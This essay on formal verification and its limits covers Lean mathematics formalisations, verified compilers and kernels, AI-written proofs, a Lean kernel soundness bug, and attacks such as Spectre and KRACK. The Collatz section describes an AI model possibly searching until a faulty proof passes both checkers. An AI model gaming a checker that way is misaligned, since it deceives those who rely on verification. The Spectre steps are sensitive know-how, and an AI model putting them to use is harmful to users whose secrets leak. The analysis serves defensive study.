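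Someone would notice this mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement (leaving aside bugs in Lean itself). A mistake that made the statement too weak might go unnoticed. Suppose the author had instead required *a*, *b* and *c* to be odd. Then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is even and *cⁿ* is odd, so the statement has a one-line proof, and someone could announce that Lean had verified Fermat's Last Theorem.

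Sometimes the code leaves out a paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of 290 results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard thinks it released some work before the formalisation was complete. A reader who sees only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could wrongly assume that the code proves the main theorem. The code is still useful where it covers the main result. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

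A person who knows Lean can check a two-line statement at a glance, but some statements take thousands of lines. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently takes over 10,000 lines on top of Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what the formal statement means, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. He writes that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

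A successful proof is good evidence that a theorem's statement isn't too strong, but poor evidence that it isn't too weak. If someone had defined one of the listed groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof would exist. But if a definition were so broad that it matched groups it shouldn't, the theorem would only be easier to prove.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

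The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that it can, and published a written proof and a Lean formalisation. Willison's blog post of the same title (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the system found the proof in about 88 hours and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

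In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. They deny that the code checks the written proof, because their arguments differ in places.

One difference is in a lemma that bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation. To control the solution's first *m* derivatives, the paper uses *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean version uses *m* + 5. Both arguments sum an infinite series, but the terms shrink faster in the Lean version, which requires one more derivative. The Lean lemma is weaker because it assumes more, but the functions it covers are infinitely smooth and always have another derivative, which is presumably why the main theorem is unaffected.

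The other difference is in a step toward proving that two solutions must be identical. The paper bounds a pressure term using only the size of the difference between the solutions' velocities in a region. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place, and its proof is different.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim either written argument is wrong. But many people read a proof of this kind mainly for its methods, and a mathematician who wants to use the paper's sharper lemma elsewhere can't rely on Lean for it.

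Lean can accept a formal proof that doesn't match the argument it was meant to formalise. Bastounis and colleagues asked a chatbot to formalise a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof claimed that the expression equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0 instead of 1. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)². Systems like this revise their work until Lean accepts it, but Lean doesn't compare it with the original text. If the original argument is wrong, they can succeed only by departing from it.

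They argue that translating the Lean proof back into English would not settle the matter, because someone would have to check that translation too. Claimcheck's error rates suggest that this problem is manageable for short statements, but the benchmark contains only single statements, so we can't tell from them whether it is manageable for a proof of this size.

AI systems can nevertheless help find the discrepancies. When the team asked GPT-6 Astra about each of the two passages and said they suspected a mistranslation, it described the problem in about three minutes. But the team had told it where to look, and they still had to check its answers carefully by hand.

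### What an impossibility result rules out

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can faithfully translate all mathematical writing into Lean. Their argument uses an imaginary textbook with a numbered list of polynomials. For one polynomial, *p*, the author defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

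The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if *n* exists. Take *p* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*. The equation has the solution *x*₁ = *n*, *x*₂ = 0 for every *n*, so there is no smallest *n* without a solution, and *r* is undefined. A faithful translator should refuse to translate the passage, but a careless one can use a standard Lean function that returns the smallest element of a set, or 0 if the set is empty. Lean then takes *n* to be 0 and *r* to be 1 without warning, and accepts the proof.

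To be right every time, a translator would have to decide, for each polynomial on the list, whether *n* exists. No program can do this in general when the polynomials have nine or more unknowns. Nor can any program solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, and even a device that solved it would not give a program enough help to decide whether *n* exists. More elaborate definitions make the problem harder still, without limit.

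The result is less limiting in practice than it sounds. Nobody can write a program that decides, for any given program, whether it finishes, but engineers routinely prove that particular programs do. Similarly, the result leaves open whether a translator could be right about nearly all the mathematics that people actually write. But it rules out a tool that always gives an answer and is always right, so a tool that is never wrong must sometimes return "unknown". For the textbook passage, a translator could also add the explicit assumption that *n* exists. That would change the textbook's claim, but readers could see the change and object to it.

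The failures found in practice have much simpler causes. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the results. Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of one book's target statements, but a user couldn't find one without a fatal error. Another user reported that the project's proofs in algebraic geometry covered exactly what was already in Mathlib. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mainly with other AI systems. The translations were far worse than claimcheck's scores would suggest, perhaps because a textbook's statements depend on one another's definitions, so one bad definition can spoil many theorems.

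### Making a wrong specification show itself

A specification that is too weak tends to pass unnoticed, so the most useful tests check that it rejects wrong answers. Lahiri recommends changing a correct answer and checking that the specification rejects the result. The changes should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make, because almost any specification will reject an absurd answer. Amster and colleagues describe another approach, used by a system called AlphaVerus, which tries to write a trivial program that satisfies the specification. This would quickly find the program that "sorts" every list by returning an empty one. Neither test exposes an impossible precondition, so engineers also need a list of inputs that the specification must accept.

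Proofs can also help check a specification if they establish several independent properties. Sosso and colleagues suggest writing a program and proving that it satisfies the specification, which rules out specifications that no program can meet. Experts can check a long mathematical definition by proving facts that they know should follow from it, such as the number of elements in a particular group. If the definition is too broad, the main theorem may still be provable, but one of these facts probably won't be.

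The properties have to be derived separately as well as written differently. The nine shared misunderstandings in Wang and colleagues' data arose because one specification was based on the other. Separate readings of the requirement by a person, or by different models, are less likely to contain the same mistake. In the CLEVER audit, GPT-5.4 and Kimi between them flagged the benchmark as at fault in 77 of the 81 problems where Claude's runs had found a faulty specification or definition.

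A person has to read the statement, and this works best when the statement is short. In verified software, an engineer can keep the specification to a page while the program and proof run to thousands of lines. In mathematics, authors can build on definitions that experts have already checked, such as those in Mathlib, so readers need to examine only the new ones. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture will become easier to check as the library grows.

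People who can't read formal languages can still judge examples. TiCoder, a tool Lahiri describes, has a model write several candidate programs and looks for inputs that give different outputs. It then asks the user about one of these inputs, for instance whether the elements shared by 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should be 2, 2. If the user says no, the tool discards every candidate that returns 2, 2. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84% with the tool. The study was small and used short benchmark problems. The tool also depends on differences among the candidates, so it can't reveal a misreading of the request that they all share.

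## Where verified software has failed and where it has held

Even when a specification matches its author's intent, a proof holds for the running system only if certain things that nobody has proved also work correctly. Engineers call these the trusted base. It usually includes the proof checker, the hardware, the compiler and any unverified code around the verified part. The specification is also part of it.

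If proof works as its defenders claim, verified software should fail only where the trusted base is at fault, and the record since 2011 largely supports this. Most of the failures fit one of the four types in the patient monitor example: a weak specification, a false assumption about the world, a machine that doesn't behave as described, or a vocabulary that lacks a needed distinction. In a few others, the tools accepted something nobody had proved.

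### A verified compiler under random testing

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and an error in the compiler can break a correct program. CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, comes with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the program's behaviour.

In 2011 Xuejun Yang and three colleagues at the University of Utah described testing 11 C compilers, including CompCert. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results, so if two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, 79 of them in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two leading open-source compilers.

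They also found bugs in CompCert. One involved the expression −1 <= (1 && *x*). The part in brackets is either 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and the result should be 1. CompCert's code returned 0, as if it had treated −1 as a huge positive number. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which reads the source code and which the proof did not cover at the time. Two more arose because CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor omitted the limit on a 16-bit field. CompCert therefore produced an instruction containing −44,432, which doesn't fit in that field. The next tool in the chain rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted.

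The team found no errors in CompCert's middle stage, which rewrites programs to make them faster, although every other compiler they tested had errors there. By early 2011, after about six processor-years of testing, the version of CompCert under development was the only compiler for which Csmith could not find a wrong translation. By then, CompCert's main developer had extended the proof to more of the front end, partly in response to the team's reports.

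Testing improved the other compilers too. In 2019 John Regehr, one of the four, ran a million Csmith tests on LLVM overnight and found no crash or wrong translation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Csmith's programs have a restricted form and LLVM's developers had spent years fixing the bugs that such programs trigger. CompCert's proof covers every program in the part of C it supports.

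### The seL4 kernel and its assumptions

A kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls memory and decides which programs can communicate. In 2009 a team in Sydney finished a proof that the C code of a small kernel, seL4, matches its specification. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. The work exposed 144 defects in the code that earlier testing and use had missed.

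The team published its assumptions along with the proof. In 2009 it assumed the correctness of the compiler, the hardware, a few hundred lines of hand-written assembly code, the code that starts the kernel, and the management of the processor's caches. It also had to make an assumption about attached devices, because a network card that writes directly to memory could overwrite the kernel. Engineers must either disable this ability or trust whatever controls it. In 2013 members of the team proved that the compiled code matched the C code for one type of processor, which removed the need to trust the compiler on that processor.

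In 2015 the American defence research agency DARPA gave professional hackers six weeks to attack an unmanned helicopter whose computer ran the seL4 kernel. They started with control of one part of the software but could not reach the rest. This was a realistic test of whether the kernel keeps programs apart, though one team's failure is weak evidence of what a better-funded attacker could do.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that both CompCert and seL4 have had bugs despite extensive peer review. He wants people to name the properties they have proved and the components they trust, instead of describing software as "formally verified". The seL4 team's list is a good model because a buyer can ask which items hold for a particular device.

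### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system runs on several computers, which have to agree even when messages go missing or one of them crashes. They follow rules called protocols, which are notoriously hard to program correctly. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols.

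Eleven of the bugs were in or around the shim layer, the mostly unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two were in specifications. The following table sorts them by the four ways to fail, with a separate row for the tools. In the table, the network counts as part of the world and the shim layer as part of the machine.

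| Kind of failure | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak specification | 2 | A version of IronFleet that could carry out a repeated request twice still passed |
| False assumption about the world | 2 | Chapar assumed that every message between servers arrives exactly once |
| Machine departs from its description | 8 | Verdi assumed that one read from the network returns a client's whole request |
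| Missing distinction | 1 | Verdi's proof did not deal with stack memory, which could run out |
| Faulty tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool could report success after the prover had crashed |

Chapar was supposed to guarantee that anyone who sees an effect also sees its cause. Suppose Ann stores "no question yet", then replaces it with a question, and Bob reads the question and posts a reply. If the network then delivered Ann's first message a second time, Chapar's server would apply it again, so Carol could read Bob's reply but find no question. The algorithm was correct for a reliable network, but the shim layer sent messages in a way that could lose or duplicate them.

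Verdi could lose data permanently. After every 1,000 events it saved a snapshot of its state, but the shim layer erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on the disk. If the computer crashed between those two steps, neither snapshot survived.

The bug in IronFleet's build tool was worse in one respect, because it could undermine any proof. The tool read only the verifier's first message, which reported no errors, and missed a second one reporting that the prover had crashed. It then built the program, even if the program contained a plainly false claim. Another bug, a mismatch between 32-bit and 64-bit files, did make the prover crash.

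Specifications were at fault less often. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable its protection against repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that it was not a bug, because the property they had proved did not include that protection. A programmer who built a payment service on IronFleet might have assumed that the proof covered repeated requests.

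For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues read a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. They warn against comparing totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. But they also searched the verified protocols deliberately and found no bugs in them. They attribute this to redundancy, since a mistake in verified code survives only if a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, happens to hide it. IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three verified systems and no shim-layer bugs, which fits this explanation.

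Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, objected to the comparison. He wanted to know which method produces the most reliable software for a given amount of effort, so he thought the verified systems should be compared with systems that had received the same effort in other forms. The criticism is fair, and it applies to both this study and the compiler tests. A team that spent years on proofs might have done nearly as well by testing for as long. AI has since greatly reduced the effort that both proofs and testing require.

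The study shows that the boundary between verified and unverified parts, usually a few hundred lines of code, is a good place to test. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests only this boundary, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

The same pattern appeared in a more recent test. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes running a verified Lean version of zlib on generated inputs. In 105 million runs, the application code had no memory errors, according to results quoted in jmason.ie's post of the same title (2026). There were two bugs, both outside the part that the proofs covered. One was in the runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. It was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory.

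### The Wi-Fi handshake that stayed proved

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed how to read encrypted Wi-Fi traffic. They attacked the handshake, an exchange of four messages in which a device and an access point agree on a new key. Researchers had proved in 2005 that the handshake keeps this key secret and that each side knows whom it shares the key with. The attack contradicts neither result, because the attacker never learns the key.

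When the device receives the third message, it installs the key (starts encrypting with it) and sends the fourth message. If the fourth message gets lost, the access point resends the third. The device then reinstalls the same key and resets its packet counter to the starting value. An attacker can cause this by blocking the fourth message.

The reset matters because the device combines each packet *P* with a string of bits *K*, which it computes from the key and the counter. The encrypted packet is *P* ⊕ *K*, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. After the reset, the device uses the same *K* for a second packet. Anyone who records both can combine them:

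(*P*₁ ⊕ *K*) ⊕ (*P*₂ ⊕ *K*) = *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂

*K* has cancelled out. If the attacker knows or can guess the first packet, which is often possible because many packets have standard contents, she can work out the second.

The attack was even more effective on some Android and Linux devices. Their software erased the key from memory after installing it, a precaution that the Wi-Fi standard seemed to recommend. The repeated third message then made the devices install an all-zero key, which anyone could use.

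The proof was correct, but its model did not include when a device installs a key. It described which messages the two sides exchange and who knows which keys, so it could not distinguish a device that installed its key once from one that installed it twice. No specification written in those terms could forbid the second installation. People wanted nobody else to be able to read their traffic, and a secret key guarantees that only if the device also uses the key properly. Once someone had seen the problem, the repair was simple, and updated devices install each key only once.

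### Crash proofs for 123 libraries

Specialists wrote the proofs for the verified systems of 2017 by hand. Claude's proofs about open-source libraries, which Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published in October 2026, cover existing code on a far larger scale. The researchers started from fuzz tests, which run a library on many generated inputs to find inputs that crash it. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests for many open-source libraries. Each test enters the library at a particular point.

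EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). A fuzz test checks this only for the inputs it tries, and no amount of testing could cover all of the more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs. Claude completed the proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries within a few weeks. They total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The proof assistant Rocq checked all of them with its kernel, the small central program that accepts or rejects proofs.

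The proofs are about compiled code, so readers have to trust a mathematical model of the machine instead of the compiler. The model describes a RISC-V processor and the behaviour of Linux, with a fixed amount of memory, and each program runs as a single thread with all its code in one file.

The Russian news site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. The fixes may be the most useful result for people who run the software now, since a fix helps them whether or not they trust the proofs.

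Several of the stated limitations concern the machine model, which leaves out multithreaded programs, libraries loaded at run time, and hardware faults. Most phones and servers also use ARM or x86 processors, so their users run different compiled code from the code in the theorems. The specification is also deliberately weak. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it, and so would one with a serious fault in a function that no fuzz test reaches. EconoTimes notes that the guarantee does not rule out other bugs in the libraries.

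In a second experiment, which needed a much richer specification, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. CPython, the standard version of Python, has no official mathematical description, so the researchers could only check by testing that theirs was right. They ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the interpreter and CPython. According to OpenNET, the results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the other 850 or so were known edge cases.

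Other teams have since addressed some of the gaps. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux process on an x86 processor. Leip believes it is the first published proof of this kind. The x86 instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V, but far more computers use it.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs that go beyond ruling out crashes. In November, a team at Google used AI agents to prove security properties of libsignal, the code behind the messaging app Signal, as compiled for ARM processors. One of these properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages. These proofs connect the protocol to the unmodified code that carries it out, whereas the Wi-Fi proof concerned a protocol on paper. This connection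 makes it harder to overlook a step such as installing a key, although the properties still have to be the ones users need.

The proofs run to about 6.5 million machine-checked lines and rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, including the specifications and the model of the processor. That is still a lot for a reader to check, and an error in one of those lines could make a theorem much weaker than it looks. Keles similarly argues that work on compiled code in general shortens the list of things to trust, but that the models of the processor and of Linux remain on the list and need testing of their own.

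### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

All of these projects also depend on the program that checks the proofs. Someone got an invalid proof past such a small, well-examined program seven months after Kleppmann (2025) called this "virtually impossible" in *Prediction*, a forecast that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream.

According to the Collatz conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody has found an exception. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof, written with AI assistance, which Lean accepted. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement that can never be true. Any statement follows from False, so the same method could also have proved the conjecture. Lean's creator explains the fault in *Postmortem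 for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). His team had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

The fault was in how Lean's kernel handled certain definitions of data. A tree, for example, might be defined as a label and a list of smaller trees, and the kernel builds an auxiliary type to represent that list. If a type had a parameter that none of its contents used, the parameter disappeared when the kernel built the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked it. Someone could put a meaningless expression in that parameter and use it to derive False. Lean's ordinary front end catches the bad expression, but a program can bypass the front end and send a definition directly to the kernel.

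The disproof had also passed a second checker, nanoda, which Chris Bailey had written independently in another programming language. Nanoda did check the parameter. But the copy in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug. The bug made it skip a different check, and it accepted the expression hidden in the proof. Nanoda's current version already had a fix. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

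Two checkers are a strong defence against accidental errors. If, to use invented numbers, each wrongly accepted one faulty proof in 10,000 and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only one in 100 million. That calculation doesn't apply to a system that keeps trying until both checkers accept, because it may find a faulty proof that gets past both. Alignment researchers see this danger in any strong search against an imperfect test. Nobody has shown that Kumar's model searched in this way, but a model under pressure to produce an accepted proof could.

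Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, would instead make kernels smaller. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, whereas Isabelle derives such types from a few basic principles outside its kernel, where a mistake can't lead to a contradiction. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had bugs of this kind too, though he says far fewer than some other systems.

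Later events partly answer his complaint about second checkers. After the Collatz episode, a researcher at OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel and found several more programming mistakes. According to de Moura, nanoda caught all of them. A second checker is therefore useful, provided that people keep it up to date and that it is independent of the kernel. A third checker, lean4lean, had copied the relevant part of Lean's kernel and so had the same bug.

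### Verified checkers and the risk that remains

In October Lean's developers responded with verified checkers, which de Moura describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Claude wrote the first, con-leche, and its proof under the close supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which means that all the accepted definitions and theorems can be true together. Since False is not true in any model, con-leche can't accept a proof of it. This rules out the whole class of programming mistakes to which the Collatz bug belonged. Con-leche is also no slower than the official kernel, since it needs only 69% as many instructions to check Lean's main mathematics library.

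The theorem is about con-leche's source code, so a faulty compiler or runtime could still make the running program misbehave. The overflow in Lean's runtime shows that such faults do occur. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the result, con-ron, refines the original's method of checking. To pass both checkers, a false proof would have to exploit a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime and a matching fault in Rust's, which de Moura considers very unlikely. Users can run both checkers and three others with a single command.

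Some risk remains even then. The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a bug in the kernel could have let a faulty proof through, although other checkers can repeat the check. The theorem also assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel proved that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, but few mathematicians worry about this one. Size is a more practical problem. One recent Lean project has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current way of running outside checkers can't handle projects that large.

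The new checkers also cover only proofs written in Lean. They can recheck the proofs about Signal, but the 180 million lines about open-source libraries are in Rocq. Paulson notes that several bugs in Rocq's kernel have also let false proofs through. Verified kernels don't fix faults in the code and assumptions around a proof, which were much more common in the cases above than faults in checkers and other tools.

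## How abstractions hide timing, hardware and arithmetic

The proofs about compiled code in the previous section depend on models of processors. These models usually describe what each instruction computes but not how long it takes. The omission doesn't matter if a program only has to give the right answer, but it does if the program must also keep a secret. For example, an attacker could recover the key from the encryption software mentioned earlier by timing it.

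### Spectre

Programmers write for a processor's instruction set, which lists the instructions the processor accepts and what each one does to the memory and the registers, which hold the values in current use. This is enough to predict what result a program will produce on any processor of that type. The instruction set can leave out the cache, a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data, because the cache doesn't change the result. But it does change the timing. Reineke (2026) explains in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* that an instruction may take a few clock cycles if its data is in the cache, and hundreds if the data has to come from main memory.

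The instruction set also leaves out speculative execution. When a program has to check a number that hasn't yet arrived from memory, the processor predicts the outcome from past checks, saves the registers and continues without waiting. If the prediction was wrong, it restores the registers, so the program's results are the same as if it had waited.

*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that the cache can reveal what the processor did before it corrected a wrong guess. Suppose a program checks that a requested position is inside a table before looking up the entry. The processor may guess that the check will pass and read memory outside the table. It discards the result when it finds the guess was wrong, but traces left in the cache can reveal what it read.

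1. The attacker requests valid positions until the processor expects the check to succeed.
2. The attacker requests a position outside the table, where the memory holds a secret. The processor guesses that the request is valid and reads the secret.
3. Still acting on the guess, the processor uses the secret to choose which entry of a second table to read. That entry goes into the cache.
4. The processor discovers its mistake and restores the registers, but it doesn't restore the cache. The attacker times reads from the second table, and the fast one reveals the secret.

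Kocher and colleagues read the entire memory of a test program this way. They also wrote JavaScript that read data from the browser running it. Billions of devices contained vulnerable processors.

The program in this example has no bug, and the processor implements its instruction set correctly. The fault is that the instruction set describes two processor states identically if they differ only in the cache, so no specification written in its terms can forbid a secret from affecting the cache. Kocher and colleagues therefore wanted instruction sets to specify what a processor may leak, as well as what it must compute.

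### Adding leaks to the instruction set

*Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) proposed leakage contracts, which list what each instruction may reveal. Reineke gives the example of a simple processor that takes one cycle to divide if the divisor is 0 or 1, and 32 cycles otherwise. A suitable contract lists the divisor as something every division may reveal.

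The contract splits the work in two. Programmers show that what their program reveals under the contract doesn't depend on the secret. A program that divides a secret number by 7 passes because it reveals only the divisor, 7, but one that divides 7 by the secret fails. Hardware designers show that if two runs reveal the same things under the contract and start with the same hidden state, an attacker can't tell them apart. Together, the two proofs establish that the program doesn't leak its secret on that processor, and the programmers don't need to know how the processor works inside.

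The contract in this example is a sound over-approximation, because the attacker learns only whether the divisor is 0 or 1. More programs would pass under a tighter contract that revealed only that.

Hardware designers can't prevent timing leaks alone. A program that waits one second if a secret bit is 1, and 100 seconds if it is 0, leaks the bit on any reasonable processor. Before Spectre, programmers who write encryption software followed rules against letting a secret decide which branch the program takes, which address it reads, or how long an instruction runs. These rules amount to an informal contract with the hardware. Spectre showed that modern processors didn't satisfy it, because they also execute instructions that the program never actually reaches.

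Manufacturers have since made some guarantees about timing. Arm and Intel processors have a mode in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they work on, and an extension to the open RISC-V instruction set includes a similar guarantee. According to Reineke, these guarantees don't rule out timing differences caused by speculative execution, and nobody has yet written them as precise contracts.

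Researchers have proved that several small open-source processors satisfy a contract, but their methods can't yet handle complex commercial processors, and manufacturers keep those designs secret. Researchers therefore test commercial processors instead. They run a program on two inputs that should look the same under the contract and check whether the processor treats them differently. Such tests have found previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors. Although a test can show that a processor violates a contract, passing the tests doesn't prove that the processor satisfies it.

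### A legal refinement that gives away the secret

A system can also leak a secret without any hidden hardware. Suppose a program holds a secret bit, and its specification requires only that it output 0 or 1. An implementation that always outputs the secret bit meets that specification.

| Secret | Output | Does the specification allow it? | Does the implementation do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
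| 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Under the specification, either secret could have led to the output, so someone who sees the output learns nothing for certain. The implementation does only what the specification allows, so it is a legal refinement, yet it reveals the secret every time. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) credits a 1989 paper by Jacob as one of the first to show that refinement need not preserve this kind of security.

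Refinement works well for checking whether a system can ever do something forbidden, because removing behaviours can't introduce a forbidden one. But "0 or 1" is ambiguous. An engineer usually means that either output will do, while someone protecting a secret means that both outputs must remain possible, whatever the secret is.

Adding a rule about acceptable runs doesn't help. An ordinary property, such as "the output is 0 or 1", sorts individual runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and a system has the property if all its runs are acceptable. Suppose a list of acceptable runs could define secrecy. A system that can produce all four runs in the table keeps its secret, so all four must be on the list. But the implementation produces only runs from that list, so it would also count as keeping its secret, which it doesn't. No such list can exist, because whether the run "secret 1, output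 1" reveals the secret depends on whether the system could also have produced "secret 0, output 1".

McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* points out that security properties of this kind fall outside the standard theory of safety (nothing bad happens) and liveness (something good eventually happens). *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls a condition on a whole set of runs a "hyperproperty". Average response time is another example, because a single slow response doesn't break a company's promise to average under one second.

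A refinement can leak information without anyone being malicious. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) considers a program whose parts run at the same time and share a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. Whoever controls the order in which the parts run can't make a certain secret leak if the program uses an idealised stack, but can if it uses a published implementation that correctly refines that stack.

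One remedy is to define secrecy more strictly, so that any two runs with the same public inputs must have the same output. Removing runs can't break this condition, because any two runs that remain already agreed. The specification in the table would fail it, so engineers would have to fix the specification first. But the condition also rejects any program that deliberately adds randomness to what it sends.

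Even the strict condition can fail if a refinement adds detail. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) explains that several concrete values may stand for one abstract value. For example, a specification may require the answer "true" when the programming language treats every number except 0 as true. A program that answers 1 or 2 depending on the secret always gives the required answer but leaks the secret. Spectre works similarly, because several cache states stand for one state of the instruction set.

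Researchers have therefore changed what counts as a refinement. In *The Shadow Knows*, Morgan (2006) requires an implementation to reveal no more than its specification does. Under this definition, the program that outputs its secret is no longer a valid refinement. Researchers are still working on definitions that also suit systems with many parts running at once, for example in *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025).

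Engineers can also check some hyperproperties with existing tools by treating two copies of a system as one larger system. The requirement that the copies' outputs match whenever their public inputs match is then an ordinary property of the larger system. Lamport and Schneider (2021) extend this technique in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* to more kinds of hyperproperty, including the security conditions they knew of. The drawback is that a system with 1,000 states becomes one with up to a million.

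### Networks verified with perfect arithmetic

A typical task for a neural network verifier is to prove that an image classifier is robust, meaning that every image within a small distance ε of a given image gets the same label. Most verifiers ignore rounding and treat the network as a function of real numbers, which have unlimited precision. They can then check whether this mathematical function is robust without considering how a particular computer adds numbers.

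Computers approximate real numbers with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 when worked out from left to right, because 16,777,217 needs one more binary digit than the format has. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from neural networks, the function *x* / (|*x*| + 1). In real arithmetic it never decreases as *x* increases. In 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at *x* = 15 to about 0.93749994 when *x* is slightly larger.

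In 2020 few people who verified networks paid much attention to such errors. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that the errors could invalidate a verifier's results. They darkened an image until the verifier only just certified it as robust, then used the verifier to find the image within the permitted distance that came closest to getting a different label. They made random changes to that image, of at most 0.0000002 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, until the running network changed its label.

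Jia and Rinard tried this on 64 images with five ways of running the network's main calculation, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The method that used a faster but less accurate shortcut accounted for 32 of the 82. The experiment proves that the certificates were not guarantees, but it doesn't show that such failures are common, because they chose images at the edge of what the verifier would certify.

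### What an adversary changes

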